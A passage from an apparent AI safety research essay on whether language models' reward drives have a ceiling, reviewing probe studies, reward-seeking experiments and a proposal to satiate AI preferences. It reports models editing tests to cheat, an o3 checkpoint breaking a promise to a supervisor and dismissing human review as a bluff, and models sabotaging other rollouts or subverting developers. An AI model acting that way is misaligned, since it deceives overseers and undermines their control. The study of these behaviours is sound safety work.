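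A bounded-score or open-ended model has no reason to delete the file, since it would get 1 anyway. Training in such an environment would therefore favor baseline-relative models, provided that some rollout tried the sabotage. If every rollout tried it and they all failed, the advantages would return to 0. Developers can prevent this by giving each rollout its own copy of the environment, which makes the rollouts independent again, so the drives look alike.

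The test also requires a grader that scores each rollout separately. If a judge ranks the rollouts against one another, a model can raise its own reward by making the others worse. Bounded-score, open-ended and baseline-relative models then all have the same reason to sabotage other rollouts, so we can no longer distinguish them by their behavior.

### What human text suggests about scores

When training doesn't determine which drive a model learns, the model may fall back on what it learned from human writing. Some of that writing describes scores with a maximum. A student with 100% on an exam can't earn more marks, and a programmer whose tests all pass usually moves on. If a model represents reward as a grade, it may well represent it as having a maximum too.

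Other familiar quantities have no maximum. People who have a million dollars often want two million, and athletes who hold a record try to break it again. Technical writing about reinforcement learning also tends to present reward this way. In the textbook definition that Turner quotes, the learner's task is to "maximize a numerical reward signal", with no mention of a point at which it has enough. Turner has also suggested that models may learn from text the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and then act it out.

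Human text also contains examples of the remaining drives. Class rankings and grading on a curve make success depend on other people's results, while people taking a driving test only need to pass. An AI could learn all of these patterns and apply them in different settings, since the behavioral selection model allows motivations that are active only in some contexts. The AI might want every test to pass when it writes a calendar function, but want ever more speed when it writes a kernel. An offer of "a reward of 1" could then satisfy it if it took the number as a grade, but leave it wanting more if it took it as a payment.

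## Reward-related signals measured inside language models

Neither a model's training nor the human text it learns from settles whether it treats reward as having a maximum, like a grade, or as open-ended, like a payment. Researchers could look for an answer inside the model, where several groups have found signals that track how well a task is going. Most of this work used pass/fail rewards, so it provides little evidence about a maximum, but researchers could adapt its methods to look for one.

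### Probes and value estimates

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. The list is often several thousand numbers long. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from the activations. For the calendar task, they could record the activations from a thousand rollouts, note which rollouts passed, and train the probe to predict a pass. If the probe also works on new rollouts, the activations contain information about success, though the language model may not use it.

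A *value estimate* is a prediction of the reward still to come, such as the output of PPO's value model. With a pass/fail reward, the value is the chance of passing. For example, if 80 out of 100 of the policy's continuations of a half-written function would pass, the value at that point is 0.8.

### Neurons that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to read value estimates from several open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Phi. Most of the tasks were mathematics problems with pass/fail rewards. In the main tests, the probe received only the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model had generated any text.

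To find out how many activations the probe needed, Xu and colleagues ranked the positions in the list of activations, which they call neurons, by the weight the probe gave them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted about as well with under 1% of the neurons as with all of them. Xu and colleagues call the remaining ones *value neurons*.

The predictions are only moderately accurate. Across four models and two sets of questions, the probe gave a higher value to a question the model would answer correctly than to one it would get wrong in 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking the questions by length alone achieved 62%, and ranking them by the model's stated confidence achieved 52%. When the probe instead read the end of a finished answer, the figure was mostly above 80%. Before the answer begins, the model has processed only the question, so the probe may largely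 be detecting which questions are difficult.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the model's performance depends on these neurons. They took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning, set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero, and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The unmodified model scored 75.2%.

| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
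|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Neurons from a probe that predicts the next piece of text | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Neurons that Wanda, a pruning method, ranks highest | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

Value neurons matter for solving these problems, but this may not be because they represent expected reward. The drop to 1.2% in layer 5 is hard to explain by the loss of a success estimate alone, since a model shouldn't need one to do algebra. The neurons may carry something else that the model needs for mathematics and that also predicts success.

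Xu and colleagues looked for evidence that zeroing value neurons damages specific abilities. Zeroing those in layer 2 cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8% and on science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Factual recall changed little, with one test score rising from 42.6% to 46.2% and another falling from 27.2% to 24.2%. They take this as a hint that the neurons are specifically related to reward. But a model can also succeed or fail at a factual question, so if a general estimate of success matters for mathematics, it should matter for recall too. The results are equally consistent with neurons that support long chains of reasoning.

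The researchers describe the interventions as preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of rollouts might select different neurons, and some of the selected neurons might have unusually large activations, which can be important to a network for reasons unrelated to reward. They partly checked the second possibility by zeroing four other kinds of outsized or influential components in layer 2. Zeroing the most harmful kind cut MATH500 accuracy to 65.8%, while zeroing value neurons cut it to 37.0%. They still leave both questions open and did not study models with more than 32 billion parameters.

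Many of the value neurons existed before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues fitted probes to the original Qwen model and to two versions that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning. Their overlap figures imply that roughly 44% of the top 1% of neurons in the original were also in the top 1% of each trained version, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The rewards used in that training therefore can't have created the signal, though training may have changed it.

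### Using the policy's own activations as a baseline

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) train a policy using a method called POISE, which replaces the separate value model with a linear probe. The probe predicts the expected reward from the policy's activations, and this prediction serves as the baseline. For Qwen3-4B, the probe's 5,123 inputs are the average activations over the last ten tokens of the prompt and over the last ten tokens of the reasoning, plus three measures of the model's uncertainty about the next token.

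POISE makes two rollouts of each task and uses the activations from each to predict the baseline for the other, which keeps each baseline independent of the rollout it applies to. Without this swap, a rollout would get a higher advantage if its activations led the probe to predict failure, so training would favor such activations. When Choi and colleagues trained a model without the swap, it averaged 40.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1% with the swap.

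They tested the probe on four models and five sets of tasks, comparing its predictions with the average reward of eight rollouts. They also trained a conventional critic, built from a copy of the policy, on the same data. The table gives some of the results. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions followed the observed averages perfectly, and the error is the average distance between the predictions and those averages.

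| Model and task | Probe: correlation | Probe: error | Critic: correlation | Critic: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (DAPO-Math) | 0.870 | 0.141 | 0.676 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 0.612 | 0.234 | 0.056 | 0.499 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mathematics (DAPO-Math) | 0.661 | 0.206 | 0.495 | 0.241 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, coding | 0.623 | 0.233 | 0.602 | 0.222 |

The probe had the smaller error in 16 of the 20 combinations and the higher correlation in 18. An error of 0.141 is better than it seems, because an average over eight rollouts is only a rough estimate. On a task that the policy passes exactly half the time, even a perfect prediction of the pass rate would miss the observed average by about 0.137. However, the critic was at a disadvantage because it received only the prompt, while the probe also had information from a complete rollout.

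The probe was accurate enough to improve training. With two rollouts per task, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1% over 17 benchmarks when trained with POISE and 56.4% with RLOO. It averaged 56.8% with *DAPO*'s method, which used eight rollouts per task. Choi and colleagues kept refitting the probe as the policy changed, and its accuracy remained stable.

These results are stronger evidence than the value neurons that a policy's activations contain a good estimate of its own success rate, and they extend to a model with 120 billion parameters. But the training program, rather than the policy, uses the estimate. The activations would support the same predictions if the policy did not pursue reward and merely processed hard tasks differently from easy ones.

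### Signals of doing better or worse than expected

Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track the temporal-difference error, the change in a value estimate from one step to the next (the δ in PPO's advantage formula). They call these *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward.

They split each solution to a mathematics problem into paragraphs. At every paragraph break, they had the model finish the solution several times and used the share of correct answers as the value. They then trained a probe to predict how much the value changed over each paragraph, keeping only changes larger than 0.3 in either direction. This probe was less accurate, but a small share of the neurons was again enough to preserve its accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average rank correlation over all layers was 0.28.

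In one problem, for example, the model started with a low chance of success but got the answer right. The activation of one neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found the key step and again when it derived the result. In another problem, the model started with a high chance of success but made an error, and the neuron's activation dipped there.

Xu and colleagues also used the probe to guide solutions. They had three models generate four candidates for each next step and continued with the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they chose among the four at random and 67.3% when they used the model's own stated probability that a candidate was correct. A signal for recent progress is therefore useful for choosing actions, although in this experiment the researchers' search program made the choices.

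In the 14-billion-parameter model, zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers moved the peaks and dips of the same layer-5 neuron, while zeroing a random 20% had little effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of neuron may form one system. But zeroing just 1% of value neurons badly impairs the smaller model's mathematical ability, so the shifts might also be a side effect of general damage.

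### Earlier evidence from games in the prompt

Researchers had found signals of this kind before these experiments. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play a simple game described in its prompt, with instructions to get as many points as possible. In each round, the model chose left or right twice and received points such as 6 or 9. Its parameters stayed fixed, so any learning came from the record of earlier rounds.

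The researchers looked for signals with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of a standard learning algorithm fitted to the game. When they switched this feature off, Llama played significantly worse. In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a learning agent on a grid, where the agent lost a point for every step until it reached its goal. Several features in this task had correlations of at least 0.75 with the temporal-difference error, and switching off four of them made Llama's predictions worse.

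In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read words generated by a random walk on a hidden network and predicted the next one. Demircan and colleagues found a feature that had a 0.60 correlation with the temporal-difference error for predicting which words would come up later. Switching off the strongest such feature cut accuracy from 24.3%, close to the best possible 25%, to 18.9%. A temporal-difference signal can therefore be part of ordinary prediction, so finding one is weak evidence that a model cares about reward.

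*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) describes language models trained in a maze whose symbols had no emotional associations. The researchers compared activations from rewarded and punished paths and extracted a direction (a pattern of changes across many neurons) for each. The two directions were nearly opposite. Adding the punishment direction to the activations during unrelated tasks made the models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more often, express more uncertainty and backtrack excessively. Adding the reward direction had the reverse effects.

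The paper interprets this as an existing representation of how well the model is doing relative to its goals, because the directions had similar effects in models that had never seen the maze. The effects also largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, so reward is not necessary to produce them. These effects are better evidence that an internal signal affects behavior than a probe's accuracy would be. But the paper compared reward with punishment, and a model would prefer reward whether its drive was bounded or open-ended.

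### Why these signals don't reveal a ceiling

A maximum in the output of these probes is not evidence that the model represents reward as having a maximum, because Xu et al. and Choi et al. trained the probes on outcomes labeled 0 or 1. If they had labeled every pass as 100, the same activations would have produced predictions from 0 to 100. Choi et al. also replaced any prediction above 1 with 1, and they left open whether their method works for graded rewards.

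The usual measures of accuracy don't capture the scale either. Multiplying a signal by 100 doesn't change its correlation with another quantity, so a signal a hundred times as strong would also have produced the 0.58 in Llama. Rank correlations and the 67% figure for value neurons depend only on the order of the predictions, so a signal that rose steeply would get the same result as one that barely rose. The dopamine probe removes even more information, because it rescales each neuron's activation within each response to have the same average and spread. Llama also saw only a narrow range of points, so a signal that leveled off at 50 would have looked the same as one that never did.

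Xu and colleagues' reason for expecting value neurons suggests that a policy might not need to represent the level of reward at all. They start from an idealized policy for which

log π(*a*|*s*) = (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)) / τ.

Here *V*(*s*) is the value in situation *s*, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value after taking action *a*, and τ is a constant that sets how random the policy is. Adding 100 to every episode's reward raises *Q* and *V* equally, and the increase cancels out, so the policy doesn't have to represent whether the reward is 1 or 101.

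If a model did want the value signal to be as high as possible, it would have what it wanted once success was certain, because the signal measures the chance of success, which can't exceed 1. The dopamine signal measures surprise relative to the model's own earlier prospects, which is closer to PPO's baseline than to GRPO's comparison with other rollouts. Suppose the value goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1 in one calendar rollout, and from 0.95 to 0.98 to 1 in another. The changes add up to 0.5 in the first rollout and 0.05 in the second. A model that wanted a high chance of success would prefer the second rollout, while one that wanted positive surprises would prefer the first.

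None of these experiments shows that a model has the goal of making either signal high. An accurate estimate of success is useful for many purposes, such as deciding whether to check an answer, so a model whose goal is to help the user needs one as much as a model whose goal is reward.

### A test that could distinguish the possibilities

Researchers could look for a ceiling by varying the reward scale and leaving everything else the same. They might take three copies of one model and train them to speed up kernels, with these rewards:

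| Copy | Reward for a correct kernel | Twice as fast | 4 times as fast | 8 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scale | Speedup divided by 4, capped at 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Large scale | The same, multiplied by 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Open-ended | Speedup | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The models would have to read their rewards, because GRPO divides out the scale. Otherwise, the small-scale and large-scale copies would get essentially the same updates, and any difference between them would be due to chance. The researchers could let each model make several attempts per episode and show the model its reward in the text after each one. They would also need several training runs per reward scheme to separate its effects from random variation.

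The researchers would then fit a probe to the shared starting model and apply it unchanged to all three copies. Refitting the probe for each copy, as POISE does during training, would hide any change of scale, because each new probe would adjust to it. An unchanged probe may become less accurate as the models change, so the researchers would have to check that it still ranks outcomes correctly.

The signal could behave in at least three ways:

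- It saturates. In the open-ended copy, it stops rising above a certain speedup even though the reported reward keeps going up. This would suggest a ceiling on the score that the model represents.
- It rescales. A kernel that is twice as fast produces the same signal in the small-scale and large-scale copies, although one model reads 0.5 and the other 50. The model would seem to represent reward as a share of the maximum.
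- It keeps rising. The signal increases with the reported number, both across the two capped scales and at the highest speedups. This would suggest that the model represents no ceiling within the range tested.

Researchers could test whether the signal is relative by keeping the reward fixed and changing what the model expects. If a reward of 2 produces a strong signal after a series of 1s and a weak one after a series of 3s, the signal depends on a baseline. They could also tell the model the rewards of other attempts to see whether it compares its own reward with those.

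A signal could also flatten for reasons unrelated to reward. Networks usually normalize their activations between layers, which limits how large the activation along any one direction can be, and a model may represent 8 and 800 with different neurons instead of different strengths of one signal. The researchers should therefore run the same test on quantities unrelated to reward, such as prices or file sizes. If those signals flatten at similar numbers, the flattening is only weak evidence about how the model treats reward.

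Even a clear result would concern only the score that the model represents. To learn about the model's preferences, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether its choices change. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* describes a precedent in a much smaller network, with 3.5 million parameters, that isn't a language model. Changing an activation inside the network could redirect it to a different place in a maze, though some places were harder to steer toward.

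The researchers could give a kernel model two approaches that it can carry out equally well and strengthen the reward signal only while it processes one of them. If the model then picks that approach more often, and equally large changes in random directions have no such effect, the signal influences its choices. The intervention must also leave the model's coding ability intact. Zeroing the value neurons did not leave mathematical ability intact, so it could not separate an effect on motivation from an effect on ability.

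The researchers could then strengthen the signal beyond its level at the highest reward the model has seen. If the model has a bounded-score drive, the extra strength should make no difference to its choices, whereas with an open-ended drive it should keep making the approach more attractive. Large interventions can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, so small steps just above the top score would be more informative.

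## How models respond to stated scores and reward sizes

Researchers can also study how a model's choices change with what it believes or reads about reward, without using its internals. Some models disobey their instructions when they think a grader rewards something else. Most of these experiments varied which behavior earns reward, and few varied the size of the reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

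A model told in its prompt what the grader rewards may suspect a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed models' beliefs through synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code that uses list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list), while OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops. A second set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, using about 20 million tokens per copy, and gave both copies the same coding tasks. The documents state the preferences but never show a model acting on them, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

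Højmark and colleagues define the result as

grader gap = rate(*f* | G wants *f*, D wants not-*f*) − rate(*f* | G wants not-*f*, D wants *f*),

where *f* is a feature such as list comprehensions, G is the grader and D is the opposing party. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is then 60 percentage points. A model that uses comprehensions out of habit would use them equally often in both copies, for a gap of 0, and a model that sides with the leadership would have a negative gap.

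Early trials described only one party's preference. In those trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and used comprehensions. The documents now include a second party with the opposite preference, which blocks that inference.

When a model already shows a feature almost always or almost never, a gap in percentage points can't grow much, so the paper uses the difference in log-odds for most results. A rise from 50% to 59% is 0.36 on this scale, and a rise from 90% to 99% is 2.4.

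The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a single run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities without safety training. They tested three style features in 14 coding evaluations. The average gap in the grader's favor generally grew during training, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results on some other tasks were mixed.

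A further experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds.

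The researchers also tested reward-hacking versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the comparison of comprehensions with loops, the average gap was 86 points for the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the unmodified version. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points, respectively.

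These gaps measure which party a model sides with, and they can be large even if the model cares little about reward. Choices about quotation marks and loops have no right answer, so even a slight desire for reward could decide them every time. The experiments also varied only which option the grader favors. One sample document mentions a 96% pass rate for code with comprehensions, but the researchers didn't compare different pass rates or different top scores. A model that wants full marks, one that wants as much reward as possible and one that wants to beat other attempts would all write comprehensions.

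The broken promises show a little more, because the late checkpoint gave up something its developers wanted so that it could pass one task. But they don't show whether it would have given up more for a larger reward.

### A hint about what earns reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test of o3 checkpoints. The prompt contains instructions and a conflicting hint that an odd number will earn reward. The late checkpoint output an odd number more often than the early checkpoint or the released version of o3, across several wordings of the instructions.

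When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it in its reasoning and followed it. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned.

The model followed the hint when the field containing it was called "reward" and, increasingly over training, when it was called "score" or "grade". It ignored the hint when the field was called "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". This counts against the idea that the model follows any conspicuous hint. It seems to distinguish quantities that are good to have from quantities that are bad to have, although "evaluation" isn't obviously bad.

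This shows that the models respond to the sign of the signal. A model will follow a "reward" hint if it prefers the reward to no reward strongly enough to outweigh the instructions, and it could do so with either a bounded-score or an open-ended drive. The researchers would have needed to vary the size of the reward to tell these drives apart, but the variations they describe changed its name, the wording of the instructions, the difficulty of the hint and the threat of being caught.

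The last of these seems relevant to satiation, which depends on how much risk a model would take for more reward. In one variation, the prompt said that a certain percentage of responses must be checked for compliance. The late checkpoint's behavior changed somewhat with the percentage, but it sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. In another, the prompt said that a human would review the model's reasoning if it broke the instructions, and the model often convinced itself that this was a bluff. Neither prompt specified what the model would lose if caught, so we can't tell from its choices how much it valued the reward.

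People also disagree about the model's goal. Some who saw the results thought it was only seeking reward on the current episode, which they found fairly reassuring. One of the researchers replied that nobody can tell. A commenter argued that a model with long-term plans would avoid such a crude hack because it reveals misalignment, so the behavior suggests the model seeks reward for its own sake.

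The researcher answered that the checkpoint had not yet been through safety training, so it had little reason to think that looking misaligned would have bad consequences. The researcher added that the model could have correctly expected developers not to retrain it heavily over a toy example. But the researcher doubted that this model was covertly pursuing a long-term goal, because it was not capable enough at long tasks.

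The dispute over whether a model is scheming or wants reward for its own sake matters for satiation, because a high score would not satisfy a schemer. The grader gap doesn't settle the dispute either, since both kinds of model would follow the grader.

### Payoffs judged by comparison

Psychologists have long known that people and animals judge a payoff partly by the alternative it was paired with. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. They described eight slot machines in text and first offered them in four fixed pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The model was told to win as much money as possible and made 20 choices, seeing after each one what both machines had paid. It then chose a machine from every possible pair, without feedback but with the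 full record of earlier payoffs still in its prompt.

The revealing choices pit the winner of a poor pair against the loser of a richer one. The $18 machine had always appeared beside a worse one and the $21 machine beside a better one. GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine in only 17% of runs. The table shows how often it chose the better-paying machine under four versions of the prompt:

| Prompt | $21 or $18 | $27 or $18 | $33 or $18 |
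|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17% | 80% | 90% |
| Each line says how much more or less a machine paid than its partner | 3% | 31% | 63% |
| Each payoff on its own line, without round numbers | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Model estimates the expected payoffs before choosing | 97% | 93% | 100% |

Llama-2-70B showed no significant bias with the standard prompt. With explicit comparisons, it chose the $33 machine over the $18 machine in 6 of 30 runs.

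GPT-4 Turbo's apparent preference for beating a partner over winning money seems to come from how it reads a list of payoffs, rather than from a baseline-relative drive. A model with that preference should keep it after working out the payoffs, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always took the larger payoff once it had estimated them. The instructions also told the model to pursue money, so its choices are weak evidence of what it would pursue unprompted.

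The same researchers repeated the work on a larger scale, with five tasks, four models and 1,200 runs. In Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025), in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, explicit comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it on new combinations from 77.1% to 73.4%. They described the models' choices with a formula for the value of a payoff *x*:

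value = (1 − ω) × *x*_abs + ω × *x*_rel

*x*_abs is the payoff's position, from 0 to 1, between the lowest and highest payoffs seen so far, and *x*_rel is its position between the lowest and highest in the current round. The weight ω averaged 0.109 with the standard prompt and 0.257 with explicit comparisons.

Even the smaller weight can reverse a choice. Suppose payoffs so far have ranged from $12 to $39. An $18 machine paired with a $15 one has an *x*_abs of 0.22 and an *x*_rel of 1, while a $21 machine paired with a $24 one has an *x*_abs of 0.33 and an *x*_rel of 0. With ω at 0.109, the $18 machine has a value of 0.307, slightly higher than the $21 machine's 0.297, even though it pays less. With ω at 0.257, the $18 machine's value rises to 0.422, which also exceeds the 0.413 of a $27 machine paired with a $30 one.

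The formula can't show whether a model treats reward as having a maximum, because the researchers rescaled every payoff to lie between 0 and 1. If a machine paid $1,000, that payoff would become the new 1 and the earlier ones would shrink toward 0. Multiplying every payoff by 100 would leave the rescaled values unchanged. The formula could fit a model's choices well whether the model treated $39 as the highest possible payoff or only the highest so far.

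Hayes and colleagues also found the bias in Gemma-7B, a model trained only to predict text, so reinforcement learning isn't needed to produce it. With explicit comparisons, Gemma-7B chose the machine that had looked better beside its partner 91% of the time. A model that always maximized its winnings would have done so 62.5% of the time. Comparative judgments in a trained policy are therefore weak evidence that baselines or group normalization made it aim for a high advantage.

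The models in these studies are old, and newer ones may behave differently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared reasoning models with conversational models on risky choices. The reasoning models chose more rationally. They were insensitive to whether the prompt described outcomes as gains or losses, and they behaved similarly whether they read the odds or saw a history of outcomes, while the conversational models were sensitive to these details. The study did not test machines learned in pairs, but its results fit the finding that estimating payoffs removes the bias, since reasoning models tend to estimate payoffs without being asked.

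### Learning from numerical rewards in the prompt

A more direct way to study reward size is to let a model see its scores and try again. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a task, scored each attempt, and put all earlier attempts and their scores into the next prompt, labeling each score "Reward". The models' parameters stayed fixed. One task was the Game of 24, in which the model must use ordinary arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4.1 made the attempts, and a separately prompted copy rated each step from 0 to 3.

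Over 50 attempts per problem, the model solved 90% of the problems at least once. Choosing the best of a set of independent attempts solved 49%, and two methods that use written feedback solved 47% and 44%. Song and colleagues also found improvements in creative writing and simulated science experiments. Performance was worse when they set every reward to 0. They concluded that language models can perform reinforcement learning within a prompt.

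In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) dispute this. They ran controlled tests with six models on four benchmarks and found that the models do respond to the rewards, but only slightly. Reversing the rewards, replacing them with random numbers or removing them barely changed how fast the models improved, even when the prompt told the model to reason about the rewards. Corrupted records of earlier attempts worked as well as real ones.

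The newer result, from random and reversed rewards, is better evidence about whether the numbers matter, because it tests more directly whether a high number makes the model repeat what earned it. Song and colleagues set every reward to 0, which also implies that every earlier attempt failed and could mislead the model. But the two papers used different benchmarks, and rewards may matter more on some tasks than on others.

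Neither experiment can show whether models treat reward as having a maximum. *Reward Is Enough* used scales with fixed maximums of 3 for each step in the Game of 24, 10 for a piece of writing and 100 for a completed science task. It didn't vary any maximum while keeping the task the same. In its main setup, every second prompt also told the model to produce a response different from all its earlier ones, so a model that kept searching after a perfect score could be following that instruction or seeking more reward. If reversing the rewards barely changes a model's behavior, multiplying them by 100 probably wouldn't change it much either, whether or not the model treats reward as having a maximum.

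Even a model that uses rewards may fail to act on their size. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave models three options, each with a fixed reward, so trying each once was enough to find the best. Changing only the options' names took the models from nearly the best possible performance to nearly the worst. A model that picks a smaller reward may therefore be following a suggestive name.

### Asking a policy for a given amount of reward

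Some policies receive an amount of reward as an input. The best-known example is Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021. They trained a network on recordings of Atari games and simulated robots. At each step, the network received recent observations and actions, along with the total reward earned in the rest of the recording, and learned to predict the next action. To use the trained network, a person enters a target for total reward. If the target is 100 and the policy earns 10, the program lowers the target to 90.

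The policy's total reward generally followed the target, and on some tasks matched it almost exactly. When the researchers entered targets higher than any total in the training data, the policy could outperform the best recording on some games, such as Seaquest, but its results leveled off on others. In Pong, for example, a game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so no policy can meet a target of 30.

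A network can represent amounts of reward, sometimes beyond those in its training data, without preferring larger amounts. Decision Transformer plays worse when given a low target, which a policy that sought reward would not do. Its results in Pong leveled off because it couldn't play any better, so they aren't evidence of satiation. A language model's results on a hard task could level off for the same reason. A test for satiation therefore has to offer rewards that the model can get and represents as attainable.

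### Varying the maximum, the amount and the comparison group

None of these experiments varies the stated maximum, the amount of reward and the comparison group separately. Suppose a model can either do what the user wants for a reward of 6, or do what the grader wants for a reward of 10. The scale's stated maximum is 10, and other attempts at the task have earned 8. Researchers could change one of these facts at a time and observe how often the model sides with the grader:

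| Change | Model that wants full marks | Model that wants more reward | Model that wants to outscore other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated maximum is 100 instead of 10 | Sides with the grader less | No change | No change |
| A bug makes the grader's option pay 1,000, with the maximum still 10 | No change | Sides with the grader more | No change |
| Other attempts earned 5 instead of 8 | No change | No change | Sides with the grader less |

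In the first row, 10 is no longer the maximum score. In the last row, the user's option already beats the other attempts. The researchers could also try several amounts in the second row. If the model sides with the grader more often for 100 than for 10, but no more often for 1,000 than for 100, its preference may level off even though it recognizes that the reward keeps rising.

A model that cares how far it outscores other attempts, not just whether it does, would look like the model that wants more reward. Lowering the others' scores from 8 to 5 adds 3 to its margin under either option, so its choice stays the same. The researchers could detect such a model by comparing each option with a different group of attempts, as Hayes and colleagues did with their slot machines. The model would choose a reward of 6 among attempts that earned 2 over a reward of 10 among attempts that earned 9, because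 its margin would be 4 instead of 1.

Finetuning on synthetic documents could teach a model facts about how it is rewarded, with less risk that the model treats them as a test. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* found that models don't always recall such facts during a task, and exact numbers may be harder to recall than a grader's preference for loops. Researchers would first need to confirm that the model remembers the reward sizes and that reversing the grader's preference reverses the model's choices. Otherwise, a lack of response to a larger reward would be uninformative.

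Choosing the grader's option should also require the model to do something it would otherwise avoid, such as breaking a promise. If the model already chooses that option every time for a reward of 10, raising the reward to 1,000 can't make it choose the option more often.

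## Whether each drive could be satisfied

Developers can try to satisfy a model's drive without first knowing which drive it has. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Mallen describes a procedure for learning from a model's choices how much would be enough. The procedure suits a bounded-score drive, but with an open-ended or baseline-relative drive it can wrongly indicate that some amount would be enough.

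### Finding a payment that is enough

The developers start with a task like those the model will do in deployment. They fix a neutral outcome, which is what the model gets if they catch it subverting them. This could be no payment, or the average reward over the last 10,000 steps of training. They then offer the model a choice:

- a sure payment *S*, with an optional bonus for doing the task well
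- a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome the model wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome

The sure payment stands for cooperation and the gamble for subversion. The developers adjust *S* until the model values the two about equally, and they keep every promise they make to it during the experiment. The right *S* may differ between tasks such as chat and coding, so they repeat the experiment on many tasks until they can predict *S* from the task. In deployment, they give the model *S* as long as it appears to cooperate.

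For a model on the calendar task that wants full marks and values partial marks in proportion, *S* is 0.99 if the neutral outcome is 0. If the neutral outcome is an average past reward of 0.7, the gamble is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.7, so *S* rises to 0.997. A milder penalty therefore requires a reward closer to the top score. Mallen still advises against making the neutral outcome as bad as possible, because that would amount to a threat.

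Mallen tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6. He showed the model a draft of his proposal, asked it a history question, and offered either a $50 donation to charity (plus $5 for good work) or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model took the donation in one sample and declined to choose in the other, and both times it denied having such preferences. He considers this reluctance the biggest current obstacle to the proposal. A model may be reluctant because it doubts that developers will deliver what they offer, or because it expects them to disapprove of what it wants.

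Even an honest choice might not predict what the model would do in deployment. The developers tell the model the 99% figure, but a model considering real subversion has to estimate its own chance of success, and Mallen notes that current AIs often seem overconfident. A model that correctly turns down a stated 50% chance might still attempt subversion that has a 50% chance of working if it believes the chance is 99.5%.

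### Paying in chances instead of amounts

For some models there may be no *S*, because they prefer the gamble however large the guaranteed amount. This could happen only if the developers offer something other than the model's most preferred outcome, since getting that outcome for certain is better than a 99% chance of it. For example, a model with a strong preference for a perfect score and a weak preference for giving to charity might refuse a donation of any size.

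Mallen's fallback is to pay such a model with a lottery for the largest payment itself. If the model cooperates, it receives the maximum payment with probability

*p* = 0.99 + 0.01 × task score,

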